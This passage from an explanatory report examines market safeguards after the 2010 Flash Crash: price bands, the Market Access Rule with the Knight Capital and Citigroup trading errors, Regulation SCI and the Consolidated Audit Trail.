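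Most of the delay came from the stock market. Every E-Mini trade passed through CME, whose records linked it to an account, so the CFTC could see what happened in its market reasonably well. Shares traded on about a dozen exchanges and many private venues, each with its own records and clocks, and few of those records identified the customer. The SEC still lacked the customer records that the Brady report had recommended 22 years earlier. Its staff had to collect and combine the records from each venue, which is why the SEC later ordered a single audit trail.

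The strongest evidence comes from the futures accounts. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) sorted more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-Mini that day into six groups by how they traded. Only 16 were high-frequency traders, and these rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in a later version that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues emphasised that these traders' trading pattern had not changed as prices fell.

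The two conclusions are compatible, because a program that buys and quickly sells again does little harm when other buyers are waiting but adds to the fall in prices when there are none. A supervisor looking for a program that had malfunctioned or changed its behaviour would have found nothing unusual among these 16 accounts.

CME disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund in a reply issued the day after the joint report. It said the sale was a legitimate hedge, made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume, and took place mostly while prices were rising. The joint report's figures support the last point, since the algorithm sold only about 35,000 of its contracts before the low. But those 35,000 were worth about $1.9 billion, and by 2:45 the visible buy orders in the E-Mini had shrunk to about $58 million. CME also had an interest in defending its customer and its market.

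Nanex, a market data company, examined the fund's trades and raised a different objection. It said the algorithm had offered contracts above the best bid and waited for buyers, so it could not have driven the price down by selling to every available buyer. This weakens the claim that the program dumped contracts at any price, but the sale could still have done harm, because a large supply of waiting offers can hold prices down and leave other traders holding more contracts than they want.

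Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported similar doubts within the industry and suggested that the hot-potato trading might be a distraction from the real cause. Some academics looked for causes before the sale. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that trading had been growing steadily more one-sided for hours, making it riskier for dealers to keep quoting prices. Andersen and Bondarenko later found that the measure behind this claim peaked after the crash, which greatly reduces its value as a warning. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* links the crash to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps the E-Mini in line with funds that track the same index.

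None of these critics showed that the large sale was irrelevant. They mostly disagreed about why an ordinary hedge, of a size the market had absorbed before, did so much damage that afternoon. The joint report attributed the damage to a fast sale, made without regard to price, in a market with few buyers. That is still a good explanation, although the report left out a trader who was also active that day.

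### The trader missing from the official account

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London, on US charges of fraud and manipulation. Prosecutors said Sarao had used a program that placed large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. This practice, called spoofing, showed other traders a heavy supply of contracts that nobody intended to sell. On 6 May 2010 the program ran for more than two hours, until about 2:40, with orders worth between $170 million and $200 million. At times these orders made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the E-Mini market.

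The CFTC's enforcement director said Sarao was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that had helped cause the crash. The agency's joint report with the SEC had not mentioned Sarao.

One reason is that investigators used records of completed trades, while spoofing consists mainly of orders that the trader cancels. Kirilenko and colleagues worked from such records, which were an excellent source on who bought and sold but could not show false orders. CME did have the orders on file. Duffy told the Senate in May 2010 that the exchange had reviewed a period containing more than 3 million system messages. According to the CFTC's later complaint, CME had written to Sarao on the day of the crash to say that orders must be genuine. The journalist Liam Vaughan recounts in *Flash Crash* (2020) that the case began to progress only when a private trader replaying old market data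 noticed the pattern and reported it to the CFTC.

Sarao probably did not cause the crash. His program stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days when nothing similar happened. In 2017 Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin used the full record of E-Mini orders to conclude that the spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the joint report's explanation fitted the data. The spoofing may still have had a smaller effect, since false sell orders could have discouraged buyers in a market that already had too few.

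Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, so no trial tested the claim about the crash. The agencies did not revise their 2010 report. Its explanation of the price fall has held up well, but the two agencies spent months studying that afternoon and still missed large-scale manipulation.

### How a price band works

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash and before its causes had been diagnosed, the SEC approved the first remedy, trial circuit breakers for individual stocks in the S&P 500. It later extended them to other shares. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, its exchange paused trading for at least five minutes. Moise and Flaherty describe an obvious weakness in this rule. Because a completed trade triggered the pause, at least one trade at a bad price had to happen first, and a single typing error could halt trading in a healthy stock.

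The price-band rule, formally called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), prevents bad trades from happening. The exchanges proposed it in April 2011, and the SEC approved it on a trial basis in May 2012, together with the lower market-wide thresholds, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* announced. Exchanges began using the bands for large companies in April 2013 and finished extending them to the remaining shares in May 2014, four years after the crash.

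The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's stock with a reference price of $25, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The bands for such a stock are 5 percent above and below the reference price, so nobody can buy or sell it below $23.75 or above $26.25. For most smaller companies with shares above $3, the bands are 10 percent above and below.

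Suppose a burst of selling brings the lowest offer down to $23.75, with no buyer at that price. The stock enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds, during which it can still trade at $23.75. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes. Otherwise trading in the stock pauses everywhere for five minutes and restarts with an auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and matches them at one price.

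A slower fall may not trigger a pause. The reference price changes once the five-minute average has moved at least 1 percent from it and the old reference price has lasted at least 30 seconds. If the average falls to $24.60, the new bands run from $23.37 to $25.83. Because the rule limits only how fast a price can move, the stock could lose a third of its value in a day without a pause if it fell gradually enough.

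Much like CME's five-second pause in 2010, the 15 seconds give buyers a chance to arrive before anyone imposes a longer stop. Regulators chose this length and the width of the bands in advance. They could do so without settling who caused the Flash Crash, because a limit on trades at absurd prices is useful whatever started the selling.

### 24 August 2015

The same slump in Chinese shares that led Beijing to propose its circuit breaker also set off a severe test of the price bands. According to the summary of an SEC staff research note, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2 percent below its previous close on the morning of the test and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35. In the first 15 minutes, shares of more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10 percent below their previous close.

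That day the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* breaks the total down into 1,058 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds, and 220 in other securities. The trouble was severe but concentrated, since four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no pause.

An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of securities, and dealers keep the price of the fund's own shares close to the value of that basket. If the basket is worth $50 a share and the fund trades at $48, a dealer can buy the fund, sell the basket and keep the difference. To do so, the dealer must know what the basket is worth and be able to sell it.

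On 24 August dealers often could not reliably value a fund or hedge against it, because many of its underlying shares were not trading. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there, and pauses were interrupting trading in other shares. A separate rule restricted short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, in more than 2,000 securities that had fallen sharply, which made it even harder to sell a fund's underlying shares as a hedge. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's summary, displayed orders for exchange-traded products were more than 90 percent lower than at normal openings, while trading in them ran at several times its usual volume.

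A fund worth $50 could then fall to $35 because the dealers who would normally buy it had withdrawn. The bands slowed both the fall and the recovery. The auction after a pause could in principle return the price straight to $50, but NYSE Arca, an exchange where many funds are listed, limited how far an auction price could move from the last one, so the fund might reopen at $36. With bands of 10 percent either side, as applied to large funds in the first 15 minutes of trading, it could then rise only to $39.60 before it risked another pause. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* reports that 60 percent of the day's halts came while prices were rising from their lows, which means those halts interrupted a correction.

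ICI, the fund companies' industry body, argued that the bands had worked but that exchanges had not coordinated their rules for reopening trading. ICI's members had an obvious interest in this view, but the SEC also attributed part of the trouble to NYSE Arca's rules, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. According to a comment letter to the SEC, the five-minute halts were also too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some funds stopped trading again almost as soon as they reopened.

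Late openings and pauses in the underlying shares do not fully explain the funds' price swings. A large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds paused both because trading volume jumped and because dealers withdrew. Pauses were more likely in funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 and in funds whose shares seldom traded. Some funds would probably have fallen steeply even if every share had opened on time.

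The late openings also kept the older safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, from triggering. Regulators had reset its threshold a few years earlier to a 7 percent fall in the official S&P 500 index. That index used prices only from each share's home exchange, so a share that had not yet opened in New York still counted at Friday's closing price. The index therefore showed a fall of 5.2 percent at worst, while the futures had fallen 7 percent and the basket of shares, valued at the latest trades on any venue, had fallen 8 percent.

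Company shares and funds are priced differently, so extending price bands from one to the other was not the near transfer it had seemed. A company's share has no exact value to return to, so a pause gives investors time to think about what it is worth. Dealers can calculate a fund's value as long as the securities it holds are trading, but a pause can keep them from acting on that calculation. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* notes that assets in US exchange-traded products had grown from $237 billion in 2004 to more than $2 trillion, so regulators were applying the rule to a far larger class of funds than had existed a decade earlier.

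### Repairing and checking the bands

SEC staff published their research note on 29 December 2015, four months after the event. National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) highlights the staff's discussion of the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges. The SEC note gave detailed facts and made no policy recommendations, but exchanges soon began changing the rules.

One amendment, approved in April 2016, changed the starting point of the bands for shares that had no opening trade, from the midpoint of the first quotes to the previous day's closing price. The midpoint could be far from any sensible price. If a stock worth $20 opened with a bid of $10 and an offer of $50, the midpoint was $30, and even a wide band of 20 percent barred trades below $24. The amendment prevented such cases, although the previous close would also be a poor guide on a morning like 24 August.

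A second amendment, filed in late 2016, required other venues to wait for a stock's home exchange to reopen trading after a pause. Previously, they could resume ten minutes after the pause began, even if the home exchange had not reopened the stock. The exchanges also agreed on a common way to widen the limits on an auction price in steps when buyers and sellers remained out of balance, so that a fund could return to its value with fewer pauses. The amendments addressed the specific faults of that morning. By the time the SEC made the LULD Plan permanent in April 2019, the exchanges had reached their eighteenth amendment, and the total is now at least 23.

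It is less clear whether the bands improved on the simpler breakers of 2010. Moise and Flaherty found that shares in large companies were paused less often under the bands than under the breakers, but shares in smaller companies were paused more often. They also counted cancelled trades, a rough measure of trades at mistaken prices, and found no overall reduction. Cancelled trades fell when the bands first covered large companies, but they also fell among smaller companies that had no bands yet, so something else must have caused at least part of the decline. Once the bands covered all shares, cancelled trades were more common than under the old breakers. This result is weaker than it looks, because the trading database does not show why a trade was cancelled. Still, it does not support one of the main claims for the bands, that they would reduce trades at mistaken prices.

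After a trading pause, prices tended to return to the range of the earlier price bands, which suggests that many pauses had interrupted a brief shortage of orders rather than a real change in value.

The exchanges and FINRA now check the bands every year. In 2025, the LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states, of which about one in nine led to a pause. Most disturbances ended within the 15-second stage, which is evidence that the stage is useful. Of the 10,763 pauses, 17 percent came in the first 15 minutes of the day, which make up less than 4 percent of trading hours. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands.

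The report's method could hardly have shown whether the price bands helped. It compares the number of trading pauses in one year with the number in the year before, and a change could reflect calmer markets, different securities or badly placed bands. A stronger test would compare similar stocks with different bands, or estimate what investors gained and lost when trading stopped. The tables also contain spreadsheet errors, and one gives a median of 0.2 limit states a day, which is impossible for a count of whole events. This case suggests that regulators became much better at intervening within seconds than at finding out whether the intervention helped.

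The bands still apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Investors can already trade shares overnight on alternative trading systems, and as of May 2026, US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading that December. The committee said it would shortly propose bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., using data from the alternative trading systems. It was trying to have them ready before the exchanges opened at night, whereas the 2010 price limits came after the crash.

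## Knight Capital and the duty to control one's own machines

Circuit breakers and price bands stop trading for everyone, whoever caused the trouble. The Market Access Rule instead requires each broker-dealer to block bad orders, its own and its customers', before they reach a market. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in updating its own software.

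### What a broker must check

The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash. It was most worried about "naked" access, in which a broker let a customer such as a hedge fund send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, with no checks on the way. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the final rule, estimates that a malfunctioning algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

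The rule therefore requires pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed either. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or because they duplicate earlier orders. Other checks enforce existing law, for example by blocking orders placed during a trading halt or by unauthorised people.

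The credit and capital limits apply to orders sent as well as completed trades. Suppose a customer with a limit of $1 million has bought $300,000 of shares and has another $600,000 of orders waiting. A new order for $200,000 would bring the total to $1.1 million, so the broker's system must reject it. A check that counted only completed trades would let it through. Because some traders cancel most of their orders, the SEC lets brokers count waiting orders at less than full value if a reasonable model supports the discount.

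The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It may buy the software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may change a limit. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the checks would be policing itself. A broker can assign some of the legal checks by written contract to another registered broker that knows the customer better, but it stays responsible for them. Some firms wanted exchanges to run the checks so that every order would face the same ones. The SEC left the duty with brokers but allowed exchanges to add their own checks. Every year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

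Other critics thought the rule went too far in covering brokers trading for themselves, because the real danger was naked access. The SEC answered that software can malfunction under any arrangement. Knight soon confirmed this, since its orders came from its own router. But the SEC also expected many of these brokers' existing controls to largely satisfy the rule, and Knight's compliance staff concluded the same about their own firm's controls.

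Two weeks before the July 2011 deadline, the SEC (2011) gave brokers until 30 November to develop and test the credit and capital limits. Eight months after the new deadline, Knight still had no firm-wide capital limit that could block an order.

### One server out of eight

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC settlement whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, describes the failure. Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders for different trading venues. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From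 then on, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if anything activated it.

In July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, to begin on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code for it and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

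On 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

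Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades the system could not match to an order. Knight had given the account a $2 million limit, but its monitoring program did not display limits, send alerts or block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there as well.

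Knight needed a kill switch, a function that cancels all of a system's open orders and stops it from sending more, along with instructions on when to use it. It had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

### Which control would have stopped it

| When | What Knight lacked | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
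| 2005 | A retest of Power Peg after the change | Shown that the code no longer stopped |
| From 27 July 2012 | A second technician's check | Found the missed server |
| 8:01 a.m. on 1 August | Error messages that staff had to act on | Given Knight 89 minutes to fix the server |
| 9:30 a.m. | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Blocked the surplus orders almost at once |
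| Soon afterwards | A capital limit that blocked orders | Capped the unwanted position |
| During the 45 minutes | A kill switch for the router, with instructions | Ended the trading sooner |

The rule expressly required two of these safeguards: a check for mistaken or duplicate orders and a capital limit. The check would have worked best, because it could have caught the surplus as soon as the router bought or sold more shares than a customer had ordered.

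A capital limit works more slowly, but it would still have saved Knight most of the money. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the $2 million limit on the holding account would have stopped the trading in about a second if it had been able to block orders. A limit for the whole firm would have to be much higher, but a $500 million limit would still have stopped the trading in less than four minutes. At the same rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $35 million. These figures assume a steady pace, but the problem worsened when the technology team removed the new code.

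The rule's list of controls does not include the simplest safeguard, which was to check the eight servers a second time. The SEC derived that requirement from the broker's general duty to have "reasonably designed" controls, and spelled it out after the failure. A compliance officer reading the rule in 2011 could easily have missed that it covered copying software onto servers.

Knight's annual review did not help either. In 2011 its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October another Knight desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, a response Argyris would have called single-loop learning.

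In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certification that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that Knight's controls complied. The SEC treated the wording as a violation, although it was a drafting error. The larger problem was that the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting certifications all believed that Knight complied. The signatures gave them more confidence in the controls without any new evidence that the controls worked.

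In an October 2013 settlement, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, which had already nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The risk of such a loss had given Knight a far stronger financial reason to control its router than any fine could, yet Knight still failed to control it.

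### Regulation SCI and the firms outside it

The SEC's most detailed rules on the reliability of trading technology apply to exchanges and other core systems. Exchanges had followed SEC guidelines voluntarily since 1989. In 2004 Congress's audit office recommended making the guidelines compulsory, after finding that some participants did not properly act on SEC staff's advice. The SEC did not propose compulsory rules until March 2013, and more failures followed. In August 2013 Nasdaq stopped trading in all its listed shares for more than three hours, after a flood of messages overloaded a data system and a software flaw kept the backup from taking over.

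The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), or Regulation SCI, made the standards compulsory. The organisations it covers must keep their systems reliable and secure, have qualified and objective people review them every year, and test their backup systems with their members. When a significant fault occurs, they must begin to fix it, notify the SEC and later report who lost money and how much. The SEC first wanted 30 days' notice of every important system change but accepted quarterly reports after industry objections, so it may learn of some changes only after they have taken effect.

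The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) counted about 44 organisations under the new rule: 18 exchanges, 14 alternative trading systems, eight clearing agencies, two data processors, FINRA and the board that writes rules for municipal bonds. It also quoted a warning that virtually all retail investors' orders would be executed on venues the rule did not cover. The rule also did not cover most broker-dealers, including firms with order routers like Knight's.

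The SEC limited the rule to these organisations partly because it believed they posed the greatest risk, given their role or trading volume, and partly because they were largely the ones that had taken part in the voluntary programme. Compliance was also expensive, so the SEC preferred to expand step by step. It could watch how the rule worked and add other firms later.

One of the SEC's arguments undercuts that decision. Some operators of alternative trading systems objected that, as brokers, they were already subject to the Market Access Rule. The SEC replied that that rule covered only the risks of sending orders to a market and could not replace a broader rule on technology. If so, brokers outside Regulation SCI also lacked that broader protection. ITG, a broker with its own alternative trading system, called it arbitrary to include such systems while leaving out market makers and order-routing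 firms that could do more damage. KCG, the company formed by Knight's merger with another trading firm in 2013, wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations.

The SEC's commissioners disagreed about the gap. SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*, a securities industry group's account of the meeting, reports that two commissioners stressed the need for more work on brokers that ran their own trading platforms and algorithms, while two others thought the rule achieved its purpose without unnecessary costs. Proskauer's *New FOCUS Reporting Requirement Commences January 2015* says the SEC's chair asked staff to study a similar framework for brokers.

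A proposal to cover more kinds of firm followed in April 2023, but the SEC formally withdrew it in June 2025 (LexBlog, *SEC formally withdraws various proposed rules*, 2025). Reviving it would require a new proposal and another round of public comment (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025). The Market Access Rule was still in force in July 2025, when the SEC published a routine notice about the rule's paperwork (SEC, *Federal Register 60-Day Notice*, 2025).

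### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

By 2022, Citigroup's London broker-dealer had many more automatic limits than Knight had in 2012. On the morning of 2 May that year, a British public holiday, one of its traders meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader checked a display of the total value, but it had lost its price data and was using a price of minus one, so it showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

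A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all in one click. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
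|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Whole basket | 349 | $444 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after entering the basket. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The automatic limits prevented much greater damage, as did the algorithm the trader had chosen, which spread its sales over the day and so might have sold far less than a faster one would have in the same time.

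The people watching the trades did not catch the error. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. As the market fell, that desk called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. Another team, whose system filtered out most of the suspension alerts, e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had discovered the error alone and needed several attempts to cancel.

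A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled all 349 orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, nine months after Knight's failure. Even though the London desk was its counterpart in the same company and used a version of the same system, nobody had extended the block to London in nine years.

Citigroup had also let an existing limit go out of date. Its trading system suspended sales of a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the permitted move from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the setting until after the 2022 error.

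The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, had been warning Citigroup about its controls for years. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) recounts that in November 2020 the regulator singled out the lack of preventive controls, including pre-trade checks. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. In another system, traders changed a limit on order size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised the limit.

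An incident in May 2021 resembled Knight's even more closely. Citigroup had switched off a check in one system because another already performed it, and a software bug also switched off the control on duplicate orders. Months later, an algorithm sent more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed the abnormal orders, but Citigroup's monitors received no warning because the control that should have warned them was off.

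Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors had found, and it kept the PRA informed. But it did not add the London block on large baskets until 11 days after the error. The PRA had seen the weakness and explained it correctly, yet years of letters and meetings had not led Citigroup to add the block.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. British rules, like the European Union's, also require firms to test their algorithms. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested each system separately without following a trade through all of them. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

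### A known limit and one firm at the gate

The Market Access Rule makes a specific firm responsible, and regulators can often measure the breach. If a broker's capital limit cannot block an order, the broker is in breach regardless of intent, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight meant to break the rule. The investigation was also simpler than the one into the Flash Crash because the evidence came mostly from one firm and the SEC could trace the failure to a particular server.

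Such a rule works only if someone can say in advance what an order should not exceed. This is fairly easy in markets, because every order has a price and a size. Even so, Citigroup allowed up to $2 billion for each stock in a basket. The FCA judged this limit too high after the error, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million. Knight's case also shows that a limit catches only the kind of error its designers had in mind. Its router had a limit on prices, but the trouble came from the number of orders, and the price limit did not apply to the 212 orders involved.

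The rule also relies on every order passing through a responsible firm. Only registered brokers can be members of a US exchange, so the SEC could put the duty on them. Some alternative trading systems accepted orders from customers who were not brokers, so the SEC made the systems' operators run the checks. If an AI agent trades through a customer's brokerage account, its orders have to pass the same checks. But when it sends an e-mail or deletes a file, there may be no firm with a legal duty to check the action first.

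## The audit trail: building a record of every order

Scattered records slowed the SEC's investigation of the Flash Crash, so on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, it proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of every order in US shares and options. The exchanges and FINRA did not report it complete until July 2024. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule that created the CAT and to run the database itself.

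### What investigators had in 2010

For decades, regulators sent brokers questionnaires called blue sheets, after the colour of the paper, to ask about their trades. An electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that these records name the customer behind a trade but cover only completed trades, so they don't show which orders a trader changed or cancelled. Brokers supply them only on request.

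Other records did include orders, but each covered only part of the market. FINRA's predecessor had built one for Nasdaq shares under a 1996 settlement with the SEC, and a group of options exchanges had built another under a settlement in 2000. To follow an order from one venue to the next, investigators had to convert several sets of records into one format and match them. Some sets had no field in common, so investigators couldn't match them reliably.

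### How the trail links an order

Brokers and exchanges report each event in an order's life to the CAT: its arrival, each transfer to another firm or venue, and any change, cancellation or trade. The database joins these reports in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". Suppose a customer asks Broker A to sell 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges. In simplified form, the reports might look like this:

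| Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's order for 1,000 shares arrives | Broker A | Customer code, A1 |
| A sends the order to B | Broker A | A1, R1 |
| B receives it | Broker B | R1, B7 |
| B sends 600 shares to Exchange X | Broker B | B7, R2 |
| X receives the 600 and sells them | Exchange X | R2, X3 |
| B sends 400 shares to Exchange Y | Broker B | B7, R3 |
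| Y receives the 400, and B later cancels them | Exchange Y | R3, Y9 |

The sender and the receiver both report each transfer, and their reports share an identifier. The database can use these identifiers to trace the 400 cancelled shares on Exchange Y back to Broker A's customer. It then gives the whole chain a single number.

The customer code lets an examiner follow the same customer across brokers. The examiner can find out who placed a set of sell orders that were cancelled just before the price fell, and what that customer was buying through other brokers at the time. This was not possible with blue sheets, which leave out cancelled orders. The SEC uses the trail to investigate spoofing, which prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with.

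The CAT does not cover futures, however, so it would not have captured Sarao's orders or the mutual fund's large sale. The SEC had good reason to start with shares, where the 2010 investigation was slowest. But an examiner still cannot use the CAT to follow a shock from index futures into the stock market, as happened in both 1987 and 2010.

### Fourteen years to build it

In July 2012, the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to jointly design the audit trail database. They filed a plan in 2015 but could not start building until the SEC approved it in November 2016, more than four years after adopting the rule.

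The exchanges and FINRA hired Thesys Technologies to build the database, then replaced it in 2019 after missed deadlines. The new contractor was a subsidiary of FINRA, which had long run the order record for Nasdaq shares. In April 2020 the SEC agreed to let brokers begin reporting in five phases, and the trail started operating that year. FINRA kept its old order record running until September 2021, when it judged the new data accurate enough. On 15 July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the system was complete.

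Some of this delay came about because the SEC required competing exchanges to agree on a shared system and help pay for it. Funding was especially hard to settle, and the SEC approved a detailed funding model only in 2023, on the fifth proposal.

By then the SEC had spent a decade using a much simpler tool, the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which it obtained around 2013 from Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm. MIDAS collects the data feeds that exchanges already supply to traders, so the SEC did not have to wait for thousands of brokers to report new data. Staff can use it to study how prices and displayed orders changed from moment to moment.

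MIDAS generally does not identify who was behind those orders. The SEC acknowledges that even the combined feeds do not let regulators track an order from its origin through each broker to its end. In the example above, MIDAS might show 400 shares appearing on Exchange Y and then disappearing, but it would not connect them with the 600 on Exchange X or with the customer. Regulators can use these data to study how quickly a market loses its buyers, but they need more than this to build a manipulation case.

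Thesys was an affiliate of Tradeworx, so the difference in speed probably had more to do with the task than with the contractor's skill. Tradeworx supplied a system that used existing data, whereas Thesys had to get data from an entire industry.

### Why it cost so much

The SEC's 2016 estimates were far too low, as figures from the concept release and from Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, show:

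| | SEC's expectation in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $37.5 million to $65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Annual running cost | About $56 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025 |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Running cost per million records | About $3.80 | About $1.60 |

The last row is a rough estimate because it divides the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume and assumes that the two years' records are comparable. Even so, it suggests that the system became more expensive to run mainly because it had to handle over ten times as much data as planned. Volume grew fastest in options, where quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Dealers' programs constantly revise their prices, and regulators must process every revision. The cost of monitoring automated markets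 can therefore rise steeply even if investors trade no more than before.

Critics also blame the way the exchanges govern the database. The exchanges and FINRA jointly own it and control its budget, while brokers only advise. FINRA has complained that four exchange groups hold 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everyone else.

The 2023 funding model made this problem worse. It split the cost of each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA, but allowed the exchanges to pass their third on to brokers. If they and FINRA all did so, brokers would pay the full cost, and the exchanges would be setting a budget without paying any of it. Two SEC commissioners dissented, partly because of these incentives.

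The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the SEC's funding order in court. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down for two reasons. The SEC had not justified letting exchanges shift the whole cost to brokers, although its earlier plan required both to pay. It had also refused to update its 2016 economic analysis, even though it admitted the operating budget had grown to five times the original estimate.

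The second reason concerns whether a regulator checks its own remedy. The SEC argued that it had properly based its analysis on what it knew in 2016. That defends the original decision, but in 2023 the SEC was deciding who should pay for the next several years of the audit trail. By then it had actual costs and several years of operation to learn from, and the court was right to expect it to use them.

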